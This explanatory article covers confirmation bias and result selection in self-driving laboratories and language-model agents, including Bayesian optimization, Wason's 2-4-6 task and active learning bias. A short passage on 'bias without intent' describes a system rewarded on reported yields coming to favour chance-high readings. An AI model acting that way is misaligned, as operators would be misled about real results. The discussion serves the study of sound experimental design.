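# Confirmation Bias and Result Selection in Closed-Loop Automated Experiments

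## How a closed-loop experiment works and where results can be selected

A closed-loop system runs experiments, reads the results and chooses the next experiment without a person deciding each step. A system in which robots carry out physical experiments is called a self-driving laboratory. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists use these laboratories mostly to search many possible recipes for one that performs well. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from high-throughput experimentation, where robots also produce data quickly but people often fix the whole list of experiments in advance.

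In a closed loop, early results determine which experiments are run later. This reduces the number of experiments needed, but it also creates a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency, familiar among human researchers, to look for, keep and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. A system that has settled on a wrong answer may then collect mainly data that agree with it.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), Jan Żytkow and colleagues first put laboratory equipment under the direct control of an AI system in 1990. King's group later built the "robot scientists" Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened compounds for new drugs. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve.

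In 2026 these laboratories are spreading but remain specialised equipment. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 at the University of Toronto alone, and notes that nobody can yet buy one off the shelf. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) reports a new one in Britain, and in November the chemicals company Evonik described using the approach in drug development. But *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues) finds few examples relevant enough to industry to attract wide funding. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) adds that existing laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for. Human help is still routine. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes graduate students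 logging in from bed at night to deal with jammed racks and spilled samples at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

### One campaign from start to finish

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives a reaction its best yield, meaning the share of starting material that turns into the wanted product. A robot can run the reaction at any temperature between 40 and 120 °C. The true yield is highest at 85 °C, where it reaches 80%, and falls on both sides, to about 31% at 40 °C. Each measurement is typically off by about two percentage points.

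The system first proposes five temperatures spread evenly over the range. The robot mixes five samples and heats one to each temperature. A run is one such experiment, from its settings to its recorded outcome, whether or not it succeeds. An instrument then separates each sample's contents and draws a curve with a peak for each substance. Software interprets the curve by deciding which peak belongs to the product and converting its size into a yield. The measured yields are 33, 64, 78, 76 and 49%.

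The system then fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the yield at untried temperatures and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It chooses 88 °C for the next run using an acquisition function, a formula that scores possible runs by their expected gain and by how informative they could be. The measured yield is 82%, and the system updates the surrogate model and chooses again. After 20 runs, it stops and reports its best result, 83% at 87 °C. The 20 runs make up a campaign.

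Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, ran the same cycle with real equipment. Their robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target absorbance, the amount of light a liquid takes up, at three wavelengths. They compared Bayesian optimization, the standard way of combining a surrogate model with an acquisition function, with an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5. Bayesian optimization started from 12 random mixtures and then chose 36 more, one at a time. Every campaign ended at 48 runs, after about four hours without human intervention. A match counted as a success if it fell within the manufacturer's specified accuracy for the instrument. Bayesian optimization reached two of three targets, after 21 and 34 runs. The agent reached all three, after 10, 23 and 11 runs. Each method had one attempt per target, so the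 comparison is based on three pairs of campaigns.

### What each kind of system can confirm

An optimizer such as the temperature robot searches for a high value without a stated hypothesis, but its search implies that the best setting is near a particular point. Good readings near that point seem to support this claim, but they cannot rule out a better setting elsewhere. In the campaign that missed its target, Bayesian optimization ended on a long row of nearly identical red mixtures, with an error about five times that of its first campaign. A better mixture existed, because the agent succeeded on the same target.

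Adam tested explicit hypotheses about which genes encode "orphan" enzymes, which yeast appears to have but whose genes nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. Adam searched the yeast genome for sequences similar to genes known to encode the enzyme in other organisms, and each match became a hypothesis. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce a test. If the hypothesis holds, a strain lacking the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain added nutrients. The robot grew both strains, with and without the nutrients, and compared their growth curves.

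To confirm, for Adam, meant to observe a predicted difference that chance would rarely produce. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, of which 12 had no earlier support and passed the test. Another six turned out to have good evidence in the literature already, which Adam's incomplete database had missed. Five of those six passed too, a useful check on the method. Adam also confirmed one hypothesis wrongly. It concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, because the strain without it grew as predicted. But that gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth. Adam's model did not represent that kind of regulation, so the rival explanation never came up for testing. (Sparkes and colleagues leave open that the gene does both jobs.)

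A language-model agent also writes the analysis and the report. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robots to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein from the contents of broken-up cells. Over six months, GPT-5 designed 29,527 recipes in six rounds, and the best cut the cost per gram from a published $698 to $422. GPT-5 also kept the laboratory notebook, recording trends, surprises and new hypotheses.

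For an agent of this kind, confirmation can consist of a paragraph of text. For example, GPT-5 wrote that recipes containing the additive spermidine had a median output of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without, and explained that spermidine stabilises the cell's protein-making machinery. The numbers are correct, and the explanation may be too. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine, and those recipes could also differ from the rest in other ingredients, so comparing medians cannot show whether spermidine caused the higher output. Smith and colleagues call the model's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

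King warns that the categories overlap, and the dye experiment bears this out: there a language-model agent did an optimizer's job.

### P-values, priors and posteriors

Suppose the chemist asks whether 80 °C gives a higher yield than 70 °C. The robot makes three runs at each temperature, and all three yields at 80 °C are higher than all three at 70 °C. If temperature made no difference, the labels "70" and "80" would be arbitrary. There are 20 ways to assign the label "80" to three of the six readings, and only one gives it to the three highest. The p-value is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05. In general, a p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the effect if the effect does not exist. King, Rowland and colleagues computed Adam's p-values on the same principle, using a computer to shuffle the labels at random many times.

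The false-positive rate is how often a procedure as a whole reports an effect when there is none. A laboratory that reports an effect whenever this test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less will do so in 5% of cases where there is no effect. If it instead tests five useless additives and reports any that pass, the rate rises to about 23%, even though the reported p-value is still 0.05 or less.

Confidence in a positive result should also depend on the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data; the posterior is its probability afterwards. If 20 of 200 additives truly raise the yield, the prior for each is 10%. A test that detects 80% of real effects finds 16 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 9 of the 180 useless additives also pass. Of the 25 that pass, 16 work, so the posterior is 64%. If hidden selection raises the false-positive rate to 20%, 36 useless additives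 pass with the same 16 good ones, and the posterior drops to 31%.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the self-driving laboratory's whole loop as a repeated update of this kind. For each possible explanation ω of the data,

posterior(ω) = P(result | run, ω) × prior(ω) ÷ (the sum of that product over all explanations)

and the posterior after one run serves as the prior for the next. The run itself enters the formula as a given. A system may therefore choose its runs in the light of earlier data without spoiling the update, provided that every result goes in and that the list of explanations includes the true one. Both conditions can fail. No amount of updating could have moved Adam towards an explanation that its model had no way to express.

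### Five points at which results get selected

Selection can first occur in the choice of which experiments to run. If the temperature robot gets a lucky reading at 80 °C, it may spend the campaign between 75 and 95 °C and collect little data on the rest of the range. Filtering designs before they reach the robot has a similar effect. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many plate designs as they needed, discarded the invalid ones and ranked the rest. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a principal investigator, scored the designs for this ranking. The top recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, so it was unclear whether the ranking helped, but it still affected which data were collected.

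Next, a person or a program decides which runs to keep. If the temperature robot discards every yield below 40% as a sign of a blocked tube, it will also discard valid runs at 40 °C, where yields are low anyway, and the curve will lose its cold end. Data can also be excluded when instrument readings are converted into measurements. In the GPT-5 project, software excluded outliers when fitting the curve that converts fluorescence into protein concentration. This is sensible practice, but each excluded point can shift every concentration read from that curve.

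The experimenter also chooses when to stop. Qin and colleagues set a fixed limit of 48 runs. If the chemist had instead told the robot to stop at the first reading of 83%, 20 runs close to the true optimum would have given it about a 75% chance of getting that reading through measurement error alone, even though no conditions produce that yield.

Instrument readings must be interpreted before they count as evidence. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that readings at three wavelengths do not uniquely identify a dye mixture, so a "match" may be a different liquid from the target. Their agent also tried several kinds of curve on its data and sometimes gave recent runs more weight. These choices could not affect how success was judged, because that depended on the instrument's reading and not on the agent's model. A system that both interprets its results and declares success lacks this safeguard.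 The A-Lab team had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outside researchers questioned whether its data supported its claims of new materials.

The last selection is the choice of which results to report. The temperature robot's 83% is the highest of 20 readings and overstates the true best yield by three points. Smith and colleagues list six recipes out of tens of thousands. They retested leading recipes in larger vessels, which removes some of the luck, but they took the $698 they compare against from another group's published figures instead of running the two side by side. King, Rowland and colleagues print all 20 of Adam's hypotheses, including the two that failed. But the accuracy they show for each gene is for the best of up to 11 nutrients, and a p-value for that accuracy is valid only if the best nutrient is also selected in every random shuffle. A program that takes a maximum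 can be p-hacking, just as human researchers are when they try several analyses and report the one that gives the result they want.

### Bias without intent

A closed-loop experiment can be biased without anyone intending to deceive, because bias is a systematic gap between what a procedure concludes and what is true. The 40% rule, for example, was written to catch blocked tubes. A reward can also introduce bias. If an operator scores a system on the yields it reports, the score rewards readings that are high by chance as well as good temperatures, and a system that learns from the score can come to favour both.

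Sparkes and colleagues list explicit biases among the advantages of machines. This was largely true of Adam, since anyone could inspect its metabolic model and see what it left out. But Adam could not detect the gap itself, so the YIL033C error still occurred. The claim is weaker for language-model agents. Qin and colleagues saved the reasons their agent gave for each mixture. This record is useful, but the model that chose the mixtures also generated the reasons, which may not describe what caused the choices. An outsider can still test the procedure without knowing those causes, by asking what would have happened to a run if its result had been the opposite. For example, under the 40% rule, a half-blocked tube that happened to read 70% would have stayed in the data.

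## Checking whether an AI agent tests its hypothesis or only confirms it

We can ask a similar question about every run an agent proposes: which result would have counted against its hypothesis? If none would have, the run can only make the agent more confident. Psychologists have used a guessing game since 1960 to study people's habit of choosing such tests, and researchers now give the same game to language models.

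### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it. They proposed new sets of three numbers, wrote down their reason for choosing each set, and heard whether it obeyed the rule. They could announce a rule at any time. If it was wrong, they carried on until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

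The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but 2-4-6 suggests something more specific, such as "even numbers going up by two". Someone with this idea may try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 100-102-104. The answer is yes every time, so the idea looks better supported with each test, although it is wrong. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the error, because the idea predicts a no and the answer is yes.

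According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. The paper also gives Wason's ratio of triples that contradicted a participant's current hypothesis (incompatible tests) to triples that fitted it (compatible tests). The mean ratio was 1.79 for participants who were right first time and 0.24, or about one incompatible test for every four compatible ones, for those who were wrong first time.

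### When positive tests are the right choice

A compatible test, also called a positive test, is a run for which the current hypothesis predicts the effect. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that a preference for positive tests need not be a bias. A positive test can refute a hypothesis that is too broad, because such a hypothesis predicts the effect in some cases where it does not occur.

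Suppose the chemist with the temperature robot now asks whether an additive raises the yield. Each test compares a run with the additive to a run without it. The additive actually helps at every temperature from 40 to 120 °C, but the chemist believes that it helps only between 80 and 90 °C. Tests at 82, 85 and 88 °C all come out as predicted, and so would any other test in that range. Only a negative test, at a temperature where the hypothesis predicts no effect, can reveal the mistake.

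Now suppose the reverse, that the additive helps only between 80 and 90 °C but the chemist believes it helps at every temperature. Every test the chemist can run is then a positive test, and a single clear failure at 60 °C refutes the hypothesis.

Positive tests are also efficient when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 200 additives work, and a theory predicts 20 that will work but is right about only 10. Testing one of the 20 predicted to work has a 50% chance of revealing an error in the theory. Testing one of the other 180 has a chance of about 6%, because only 10 of them work. Successes are often rare in searches for drugs and materials, so an agent that mostly runs positive tests may be behaving sensibly. Wason's rule was unusual because it was so broad that most guesses fit it.

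### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models in April 2026. A model saw three numbers, guessed the rule, proposed three numbers to test and was told whether they fit the rule, repeating this cycle for 45 turns. In one starting triple, −9, 55, −71, all three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed and at least one number is a multiple of three. Any of those four facts could be the hidden rule. Each model played 80 episodes. To count positive tests, the researchers had a language model translate each guess into code, then ran the code on the proposed numbers.

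The results cover eleven models, counting three from the Qwen3 family twice, once with step-by-step reasoning switched on and once without. With no special instructions, success ranged from 6% of episodes for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all eleven ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

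Models with a higher ratio tended to find the rule more often, but the ratio explains only part of their success. When the researchers switched on reasoning in the largest Qwen3 model, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model may have drawn better conclusions from the answers it got.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property, for instance a descending one after an ascending one. "Dual-Goal" tells it to look for two rules at once, DAX for the triples that obey the hidden rule and MED for all the others. A triple that breaks the hidden rule then gets the answer "MED" instead of "no", which gives the model information about a rule it is looking for.

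The two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason step by step. Among the five that do not, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, but Dual-Goal lowered average success from 19% to 13%. The prompts did not work only by increasing negative tests. Under Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio hardly moved (0.36 to 0.37).

The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models on tests that the models themselves had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, to see whether the habit would last without it. The trained models improved on the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine and by what logical rule. They still did worse than untrained models that received the prompt. The smaller model also became better at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems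 from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results come from a game whose hidden rules are mostly broad, as Wason's rule was. In such a game, positive tests rarely refute a hypothesis, so a low ratio is harmful. It might do much less harm in a search for a rare catalyst.

### Newer models choose better experiments but rarely repeat them

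Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, dates from 2025, and current models are far more capable. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well newer models choose experiments in AI research, such as how to train a small language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second, fixed model wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work on eight tasks under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

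This shows that a current model can choose productive experiments, but not that it tests its hypotheses fairly, because every task returned a clear score after each attempt and a wrong idea soon produced a low one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the estimated efficiency of two older Claude models fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance.

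They also found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. An agent that rarely repeats experiments can run one that could have refuted its idea, get a slightly favourable result by luck, and count it as support.

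More thinking between experiments may change how an agent tests. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or its current experiment had finished. It then commonly wrote numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty range for that gain included zero.

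An agent can run good experiments and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents chose experiments and used the results to work out the structure of a hidden formula, while a program fitted the formula's coefficients. When an agent failed, the researchers fitted the structure submitted by a GPT model to the failing agent's data. This structure passed the hidden tests in 193 of 210 cases, though in 57 of those 193 the program needed the GPT model's coefficients as a starting point. The failing agent's structure, fitted to the GPT model's data, passed in only 11 of 197 cases. Most of the failing agents had therefore collected adequate data but drawn the wrong formula from it. An audit that checks only which experiments an agent chose would miss this kind of failure.

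### Choosing experiments at random

Another way to prevent a hypothesis from steering the experiments is to choose the experiments at random. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, compared random choice with other strategies in a computer simulation. Simulated scientists studied an artificial world in which each observation had 20 or 100 measurable properties. To run an experiment, a simulated scientist fixed the value of one property and observed the others. Its theory was a small neural network that compressed observations into a few numbers and then reconstructed them. A lower reconstruction error meant a better theory.

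Agents that sought confirmation collected data close to observations their theory already explained well. Falsifying agents collected data close to observations their theory explained badly, and disagreement-seeking agents collected it close to observations where their theory and a colleague's made different predictions. Some agents looked for data most unlike what they already had, and others chose at random. The researchers ran about 9,000 simulations, varying the complexity of the world, the size of the group and how its members communicated.

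Agents that chose experiments at random produced the most accurate theories of the whole world. Compared with random choice, confirmation added the most error, while falsification and seeking disagreement each added about half as much. When the researchers scored each theory only on the data its agent had collected, the order nearly reversed, with the confirming agents at the top and the random ones close to the bottom. Theory-driven agents had gathered a narrower set of observations, which was easier to explain. This is active learning bias, the error that arises when a model learns from unrepresentative data it chose itself. The agents could not detect it because they could check their theories only against their own data.

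The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the work in February 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova describes the agents' "illusion of progress" but cautions that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

Critics had already questioned the preprint on a statistics blog. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica found the worry plausible but pointed out that nobody can sample at random without first deciding what to sample from, and that this decision already involves a theory of what matters. In the comments, a reader named Finn objected that the possible variables in real science are practically endless and most are irrelevant, so random search would waste nearly all its effort. Finn also argued that the simulation understated the value of falsification. Karl Popper, who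 popularized falsification, wanted scientists to seek the observation most likely to refute a theory, which can lie far from any existing data.

Dubova replied that the authors had also expected falsification and disagreement to perform best. She accepted that theory may limit which variables scientists consider, and said the results concern how to choose among experiments once those limits are set.

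A rough calculation shows how serious the objection is for a laboratory. Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients, each at one of five levels, and the product forms only when four particular ingredients are at the right level. Of the about 9.8 million possible recipes, one in 625 will work, so a campaign of 48 random runs has about a 7% chance of producing anything. The simulated scientists did not have this problem because every experiment gave them an informative observation.

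Evidence from an automated system also favours designed experiments, at least in some settings. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tested whether their system, AutoCog, could recover hidden decision strategies from simulated choices. When a language model designed the experiments, AutoCog recovered a simple habit of repeating the previous choice in all three runs, and a strategy of relying on the worst source of information in two of three. With random experiments, it recovered neither in any run. It easily recovered a third, more conventional strategy with either kind of experiment. Three runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference for the first two strategies is large.

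Whether theory-guided experiments beat random ones seems to depend partly on how good the theories are. *ATLAS* (2026), which describes another system for automated experiments on behaviour, cites simulations by Sebastian Musslick and colleagues in which random experiments beat active learning when the guiding models were wrong, because those models led to narrow sampling. But Dubova and colleagues gave some agents up to 100 random observations before the agents began choosing their own experiments, and this did not change the ranking of the approaches.

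### Making rival theories compete

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents make plausible positive findings easy to produce, so science needs experiments that challenge the hypothesis. One way to design such experiments is to state a rival hypothesis and choose runs for which the two predict different results. In Wason's task, "even numbers going up by two" and "increasing numbers" both predict a yes for 8-10-12, so the answer cannot distinguish between them. For 1-2-3, the first predicts a no and the second a yes, so the answer rules one of them out.

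Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built this principle into a system called Auto-Psych. It keeps a list of rival models of how people think, chooses questions that should best tell them apart, puts the questions to paid volunteers online, and has language-model agents propose better models. It scores each set of questions by its expected information gain:

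expected gain = uncertainty about which model is right now − average uncertainty expected after the answers

Uncertainty here is entropy measured in bits, so two equally likely models have one bit of uncertainty between them. If both give a 90% chance of a yes, the answer doesn't change either model's probability, and the gain is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, either answer raises one model's probability to 90% and lowers the other's to 10%. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

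AutoCog uses two competing theories, each with its own language-model agent. Each agent proposes an experiment that should favor its theory and a way to measure the outcome. Before recruiting participants, the system simulates both theories on the proposed experiment and accepts it only if their predictions would differ clearly with the planned 25 participants. This screens out experiments that only appear to be tests. However, if none of an agent's proposals passes, the system runs the last one anyway.

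In its studies of people, AutoCog proposed a theory that a one-point advantage counts for more at the bottom of a rating scale than at the top. Jagadish and colleagues then fixed their predictions in advance and checked them on 150 new participants with two tests, either of which could have counted against the theory. The first used questions where the new theory and an older one predicted opposite choices. Participants more often made the choice the new theory predicted, and this was true for each of three older theories. In the second test, they chose the option with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

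Comparing rival hypotheses can still mislead if the hypotheses are poorly chosen or the test questions are unusual. Prystawski and colleagues checked for this in a follow-up on reference games, in which people guess which object a speaker means. They selected half the questions for expected information gain and the other half at random, then compared the winning model from each of three Auto-Psych campaigns with the best model the system had started from. The second campaign's winner beat the starting model on the selected questions but did worse on the random ones, and its overall advantage was no larger than chance could explain. That campaign would have looked like a success if the researchers had used only selected questions. The third campaign's winner gained about equally on both halves, which is better evidence that it describes people's behaviour in general.

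### Checks for a laboratory campaign

Jhaveri, Jaffe, Dubova and their colleagues worked entirely on computers, and the automated cognitive scientists questioned people online. Because none of these studies took place in a physical laboratory, they don't establish a normal share of positive tests for a self-driving laboratory. An operator has to judge a campaign by its own hypothesis and range.

The simplest check is to count runs by what the hypothesis predicted for them. The agent must state its hypothesis and prediction before each run, so that it cannot adjust them afterwards, and a separate program should do the counting. The resulting ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is useful as a warning, but it depends on how broad the hypothesis is. Suppose the chemist's robot tests the additive at nine temperatures between 80 and 90 °C and at three outside that range:

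| Hypothesis | Rival | Positive tests | Negative tests | Ratio | Tests on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only at 80–90 °C | Helps at every temperature | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Helps at every temperature | Helps only at 80–90 °C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both rows use the same twelve tests, which distinguish the two theories equally well, yet the ratio is 0.33 in one row and zero in the other. A low ratio is therefore a reason to examine the runs, but a better measure is the number of runs for which a stated rival hypothesis predicted a different result. If that number is zero, the campaign has not tested the hypothesis against the rival, however many results matched the hypothesis.

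An agent has to test its hypothesis against a serious alternative. If it comes up with the alternative itself, it can choose a weak one, so a person or a separate model should supply at least one. A good candidate is often that something else that changed at the same time caused the effect. In the GPT-5 protein project, for example, the effect might come from the other ingredients rather than the spermidine. The two explanations predict different results for a pair of recipes that are identical except for the spermidine, so the agent should test that pair.

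Another check is how often the agent's predictions fail. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built an agent system that ran simulated experiments on teaching a four-legged robot to avoid obstacles. Their earlier system had drifted towards small refinements of its best result. In the new one, each experiment has a card stating a prediction and the result that would refute it, and the agents cannot change either once the experiment starts. The system refuted about three quarters of its own hypotheses. That rate is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues compared two versions that both used the cards, so the comparison cannot show how much the cards contributed. A high failure rate can also mean that the hypotheses were careless guesses. A long campaign in which almost every prediction succeeds is more worrying.

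Finally, the operator can choose some runs at random. The simulated scientists in the study by Dubova and colleagues already made 10% of their choices at random, and their theories still came out worse, so mixing a few random runs into the rest of the data may not correct a theory. Random runs are more useful as a test in which the agent predicts each result in advance and the operator scores those predictions separately from the rest, as Prystawski and colleagues did with their random questions.

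If a theory fails on 30% of the range it is meant to cover, and each failure is large enough to detect, ten random runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails on only 5%, the chance drops to 40%. The runs should come from the range the claim covers. In a space where most recipes produce nothing, a theory can predict "nothing" almost everywhere and pass the test without explaining any of the recipes that work.

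## Checking where Bayesian optimization samples and what it overestimates

Many closed-loop systems search for a high value with Bayesian optimization and have no written theory to check. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) calls Bayesian optimization the most widely used algorithm for choosing the next experiment. The assumptions of such a system are in its surrogate model, whose predictions determine where the system samples next and therefore which of the model's errors the data can reveal.

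### How the surrogate model predicts untried settings

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which gives the uncertainty of each prediction as a standard deviation. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity fades as the settings move apart. Most kernels have a length scale, the distance over which results stay closely related. With a length scale of 10 °C, a reading at 80 °C greatly reduces the uncertainty of the temperature robot's prediction at 83 °C but has almost no effect at 115 °C.

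Far from any data, the prediction returns to a default value called the prior mean. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) why this default matters. A low default makes untried regions look poor and keeps the search near its early successes, while a high default sends it outwards. The software usually estimates the length scale from the data, and the operator sets or estimates how noisy each reading is.

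### Three formulas for choosing the next run

Write μ for the predicted value at a setting, σ for the standard deviation of that prediction, and "best" for the highest reading so far. The most common acquisition function is

expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) ÷ σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The score is the average amount by which the setting would beat the best reading so far, counting zero when it would not.

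A simpler formula is

upper confidence bound = μ + κ × σ

This is an optimistic estimate of the value at that setting. The operator chooses κ, and a larger κ sends more runs to uncertain settings.

Expected information gain, which Auto-Psych used to tell rival models apart, also works for a single model with unknown parameters θ, such as the slope and height of a line:

expected information gain = average of [log p(result | run, θ) − log p(result | run)]

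The average covers all plausible parameter values and the results they predict. The score is again the expected drop in uncertainty, here about the parameters. For a Gaussian process or a straight line, with measurement noise of standard deviation s, the score simplifies to ½ log(1 + σ²/s²).

Suppose the temperature robot has so far made runs only between 70 and 95 °C. Its best reading is 80%, the noise is two points and κ is 2. The three formulas score two possible runs as follows:

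| | 86 °C | 115 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield (μ ± σ) | 81 ± 1% | 68 ± 8% |
| Expected improvement | 1.08 points | 0.23 points |
| Upper confidence bound | 83% | 84% |
| Expected information gain | 0.16 bits | 2.04 bits |

Expected improvement selects 86 °C and the other two formulas select 115 °C, using the same data and surrogate model. An operator therefore can't predict where a campaign will collect data without knowing which formula it uses.

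### When uneven sampling becomes an error

An optimizer is meant to sample unevenly. A chemist looking for the best temperature gains little from extra runs at 40 °C once the yield there has turned out to be poor. But the same data can mislead when someone uses them for a different claim, such as the average yield across the temperature range. Suppose a robot makes five evenly spaced runs and then 15 near the peak. The average of all 20 readings is about 75%, but the true average yield between 40 and 120 °C is about 66%. Each reading is accurate, but the average is too high because most of the runs were near the peak.

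A surrogate model can avoid this mistake because it predicts a yield for each temperature instead of averaging the readings. As with any Bayesian update, the choice of runs does not distort its predictions if the model can represent the true relationship between temperature and yield. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) object that David MacKay's 1992 argument for dismissing the worry about selective sampling assumes a correct model.

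A model is misspecified if no values of its parameters can reproduce the truth. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that when a system uses a misspecified model both to choose data and to interpret them, the misspecification harms both steps.

### A straight-line model that misses a curve

Suppose a setting x can take any value from −1 to 1. The system models the result as a straight line plus noise and chooses each run to maximize expected information gain. Uncertainty about the slope affects predictions most at the ends of the range, so σ is highest there. The system makes its first run at one end and its second at the other, then keeps alternating.

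The true curve is 1 − x², which is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. The system has sampled only at the ends, so every reading is zero apart from noise. It fits a flat line at zero, which implies that x has no effect. The line would also fit a thousand more runs at the ends very well, and those runs would only reduce the uncertainty of the fit.

We can work out how much of this error comes from the choice of runs. Over the whole range, the flat line at zero has a mean squared error of 0.53. The best possible straight line is a flat line at 0.67, which has an error of 0.09. Tang and colleagues split the error of any misspecified model in this way:

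total error = error of the best version of the model + distance of the fitted model from that best version + an interaction between the two

The interaction can increase or reduce the total, but here it is zero. The straight-line assumption alone accounts for 0.09, and the choice of runs adds the other 0.44, or five sixths of the total.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a linear model with a fixed noise level, the most informative runs do not depend on the results. An operator can therefore compute the whole sequence before the campaign starts and see which parts of the range it would leave empty.

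*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) traces a related weakness of Gaussian processes to geometry. A setting at the edge of the range can have informative runs only on its inner side, while one in the middle can have them on every side, so σ tends to stay higher at the edge. The effect is strongest at corners, where several settings are at their limits together. A formula that selects the highest σ sends runs to the corners regardless of earlier results. The upper confidence bound can do the same early in a campaign, when its uncertainty term dominates. A campaign may therefore seem to have explored widely when it has mostly tested extreme recipes.

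Bånkestad and colleagues offer a way to check, without laboratory runs, whether Bayesian optimization samples too often near the edges. The operator generates 1,000 random sets of past runs, lets the acquisition function choose the next run for each set, and records how far each choice lies from the nearest edge. The operator then compares these distances with those of randomly picked settings, because random settings also often fall near an edge when there are many variables. With six ingredients, 47% of all possible recipes have at least one ingredient within 5% of its upper or lower limit. Changing the kernel to mirror the data at the edges removed only 7% of the excess sampling near the edges with two variables and 28% with six.

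### How the bias grows with the error in the model

Sloman and colleagues simulated experiments in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. The system assumed a straight line, a quadratic or a more flexible cubic. In each of 1,000 experiments, it made 100 observations, choosing them either for expected information gain or at random, and the researchers scored its predictions over the whole range. With the quadratic or cubic model, choosing for information gain led to good predictions sooner than choosing at random, but both methods ended at the same accuracy. With the straight line, choosing for information gain led to worse predictions than choosing at random.

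They defined active learning bias as

(expected loss of the trained model ÷ expected loss of the best version of that model) − 1

where the loss is higher when the model gives a low probability to what actually happens. The further the best version of the model was from the truth, the larger this bias became. The system's choices cannot explain the increase, because a linear model leads to the same choices however wrong it is. The same lopsided data simply did more harm to a worse model.

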